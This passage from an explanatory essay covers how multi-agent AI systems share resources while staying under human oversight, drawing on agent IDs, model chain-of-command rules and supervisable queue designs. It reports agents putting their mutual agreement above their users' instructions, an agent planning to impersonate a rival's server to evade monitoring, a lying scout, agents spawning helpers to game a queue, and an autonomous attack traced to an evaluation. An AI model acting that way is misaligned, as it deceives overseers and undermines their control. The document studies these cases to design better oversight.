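Agents that settle a dispute among themselves may also put their agreement above their users' instructions, as the losers of the Mythos 5 tournaments did. Anthropic describes a trade-off in which autonomy brings benefits but reduces oversight and *corrigibility*, the ease with which people can correct a system.

Yielding was not necessarily wrong, since continuing the conflict could have made the application unusable. But the agents were wrong to treat the result as final, because only their users could withdraw the instructions. A better rule would let agents agree to pause a conflict but require them to report it and leave the decision to people.

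### The identity dilemma

People cannot correct an agent if they don't know which one it is or who runs it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving each running copy of an agent its own ID. The ID could be traced to the person or company responsible for the agent, like a licence plate, and could link the agent to any sub-agents it creates.

Suppose ten agents with different owners each have one place in a queue. If one agent creates nine helpers that also join, its owner has 10 of the 19 places. A rule that treats every agent equally then favors that owner, and the operator may not notice without IDs that link agents to their owners.

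*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to trace an agent without such a system. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

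But IDs that help people trace agents could also help agents form ranks. Rachum and colleagues' learning agents formed weaker ranks when they could not reliably identify opponents. The allies in the GPU queue also had to recognise each other to trade favours.

One solution is to show supervisors an agent's permanent identity but show other agents only a temporary number. For example, a scheduler could call three agents 4, 7 and 9 for one round, renumber them for the next, and keep a private table matching numbers to agents. If number 7 floods the queue, a supervisor can look up which agent it is, but the other agents cannot tell whether they have met it before.

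This fits Chan and colleagues' proposal, because linking an agent to a legal identity does not require making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also release less, such as only the fact that a real person is responsible for the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* likewise argues for letting anyone affected by an agent ask its vendor to trace it, so that agents would not have to disclose their operators continuously.

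Even with temporary numbers, agents might recognise each other by the size of their jobs, the timing of their requests or the way they write. In the codebase conflict, programming language alone distinguished the three agents. Agents could also impersonate each other. One agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust server identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. Supervisors therefore cannot rely on labels that agents write themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that IDs need cryptographic protection against forgery.

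Anonymity also makes it harder for agents to earn trust. If an agent takes another's turn and promises to give one back, the other agent needs to know whom to refuse next time if the promise is broken. In Anthropic's scout experiment, an agent would have had to identify the lying scout again for every decision if the scouts' labels had kept changing. Anthropic already worries that agents enter markets with no reputation to lose, and with temporary numbers they could never build one.

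The supervisor could restore some of this trust by issuing certificates that do not name the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could cover which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive data. A certificate might also confirm that an agent has given back the turns it borrowed. If other agents preferred to deal with certified ones, developers would have a reason to build agents that qualify. Detailed scores would be riskier than a simple pass because agents could use them to rank each other.

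A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. Edelman found in 2009 that websites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not.

Whoever keeps the private table also gains power over the agents and their owners. If the table leaked, attackers could see which agents are worth targeting, and a dishonest supervisor could favour some owners without the others noticing. The case for hidden identities is therefore strongest in a simple queue that one organisation runs for its own agents, where the agents have little need to know each other and the organisation already knows who they are. In a market where agents from different firms make long-term agreements, the loss of reputation would do much more harm.

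### Whose instructions count

AI companies have published rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had five levels of authority. Root rules, which nobody could override, came first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that the model could set aside if the context called for it. Quoted text, tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages had no authority unless a higher-level instruction gave them some.

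A message from another agent will often reach the model through a tool. If it reads "let my job go first", the model should treat it as information, not as an order. However, developers can also use the user role for any data they want to give the model. A developer who passes on another agent's messages as plain text in that role gives them a user's authority, perhaps by accident. The other agent's rank then depends on how the developer has connected the two agents.

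Some of the rules directly concern shared resources. The model must not accumulate computing power or credentials for their own sake, or create sub-agents without authorisation. If it delegates work, it must make sure that every sub-agent stays within the limits the user agreed to and obeys any request to stop. These limits must include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms new limits. If models followed these rules, one stop request to the agent in charge would reach every agent below it. But OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

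OpenAI has since revised the document, and published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has an updated chain of command. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

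Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also treats instructions from other agents as information by default. But it defines the model's principals by their role, so another AI agent can be a principal if it acts as the operator or user. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat this only as a report that somebody approved it, so an agent cannot gain authority just by claiming to speak for someone senior.

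Neither company's rules settle a conflict between two agents that are each obeying their own user. If one company deploys both agents, it can tell them to follow the scheduler's order, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. If different companies deploy them, they may have no shared developer to give that instruction, in which case the server's operator has to enforce an order from outside.

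### Designs that people can supervise

When agents share a goal, any clear order will do, so its designer can choose the one that is easiest to supervise. Agents with conflicting goals may also try to evade or manipulate the order. Designers have several options, which they can combine:

| Design | What people can see or control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged queue | The current order and every change to it | Agents with broad permissions may bypass it |
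| Neutral arbiter | Each decision and the reasons for it | Agents may sway the arbiter |
| Rotation | Whose turn it is at any time | Urgent jobs have to wait |
| Limit on holding a resource | When the resource will become free | An interruption may leave work half done |
| Escalation to a person | Each disputed case | People can handle only a few cases |

For each request, a log should record the agent's permanent ID, its owner, how urgent it claimed to be and what it already held. It should also show who changed the order and why. Each agent's place in the queue is not enough information. The Mars Pathfinder engineers had to know which task held which lock, and the list of auction winners on Arbitrum did not show which firms were using the fast lane. Agents must not be able to edit the log or reach the resource without going through the queue.

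Huang and colleagues tested an arbiter in a simulated negotiation. Three agents represented communities with different customs and had to plan a festival together. One wanted a large performance at midday, for example, when another required silence. A fourth agent summarised each round and scored the group's agreement from 0 to 10. In one of three runs, the score occasionally rose above 8, while in the other two it stayed near 5. When the researchers told the fourth agent to propose compromises as well, the scores in all three runs rose above 8 and mostly stayed between 9 and 10. Because the mediator was scoring agreement on its own proposals, an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement.

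Arbiters can also give in to pressure. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a moderator chose between two fixes for a faulty phone. When it initially favoured the right fix but seven of the ten other agents argued for the wrong one, it switched in all four runs. An owner with many agents could exploit this by having them all argue for the same side. A fixed program or a lottery cannot be persuaded, so either would be a safer way to order a queue. A language-model arbiter makes more sense when agents need a compromise that nobody has thought of yet.

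Rotation gives no agent a permanent advantage, and anyone who knows the rota can check whether it is being followed. Combined with a time limit, it also guarantees a maximum wait. If *n* agents take turns and none may hold the resource for longer than *L*, no agent waits more than

$$(n-1)L$$

for its next turn. With ten agents and a limit of five minutes, this is 45 minutes. Without the time limit, one agent that gets stuck could make all the others wait indefinitely. If agents can create helpers, the turns should go to owners instead of individual agents.

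A time limit also removes one of the conditions for deadlock, because the operator can take a resource back. But interrupting an agent while it is changing a file could corrupt the file. Chan and colleagues propose *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's actions and would make such interruptions safer. Some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo, so the scheduler should let the agent finish them or check that there is enough time before the agent starts. The operator could also give every owner a few passes to skip the queue for urgent jobs, and log each use.

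Escalation should not depend on agents asking for help. GPT-4o asked what the user meant when Huang and colleagues gave it ambiguous requests directly, but it did not ask in any of the 12 runs where it was the first agent in a travel-booking or trading pipeline. For example, it picked one of several towns called Springfield, and the later agents acted on its choice. A trigger outside the agents would be more reliable, such as an alert when one has waited for more than an hour. Chan and colleagues call such a monitor, combined with a way for someone to intervene, an *oversight layer*.

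Such alerts must also be rare enough for people to handle. If a scheduler makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 1% of them to a person who spends three minutes on each, the reviews take five hours a day. The queue also needs a rule for what happens while a decision awaits review. If everything stops until the person responds, any agent can block the others by starting a dispute, so it is usually safer to let the rota continue.

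An operator can adopt most of these designs alone. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas IDs work only if other parties recognise them. Researchers do not yet seem to have compared how well people can supervise agents under each design. They could do so by secretly making one agent in each system wait too long, then measuring how quickly operators find out which agent it is, why it is waiting, and how to get it moving again.
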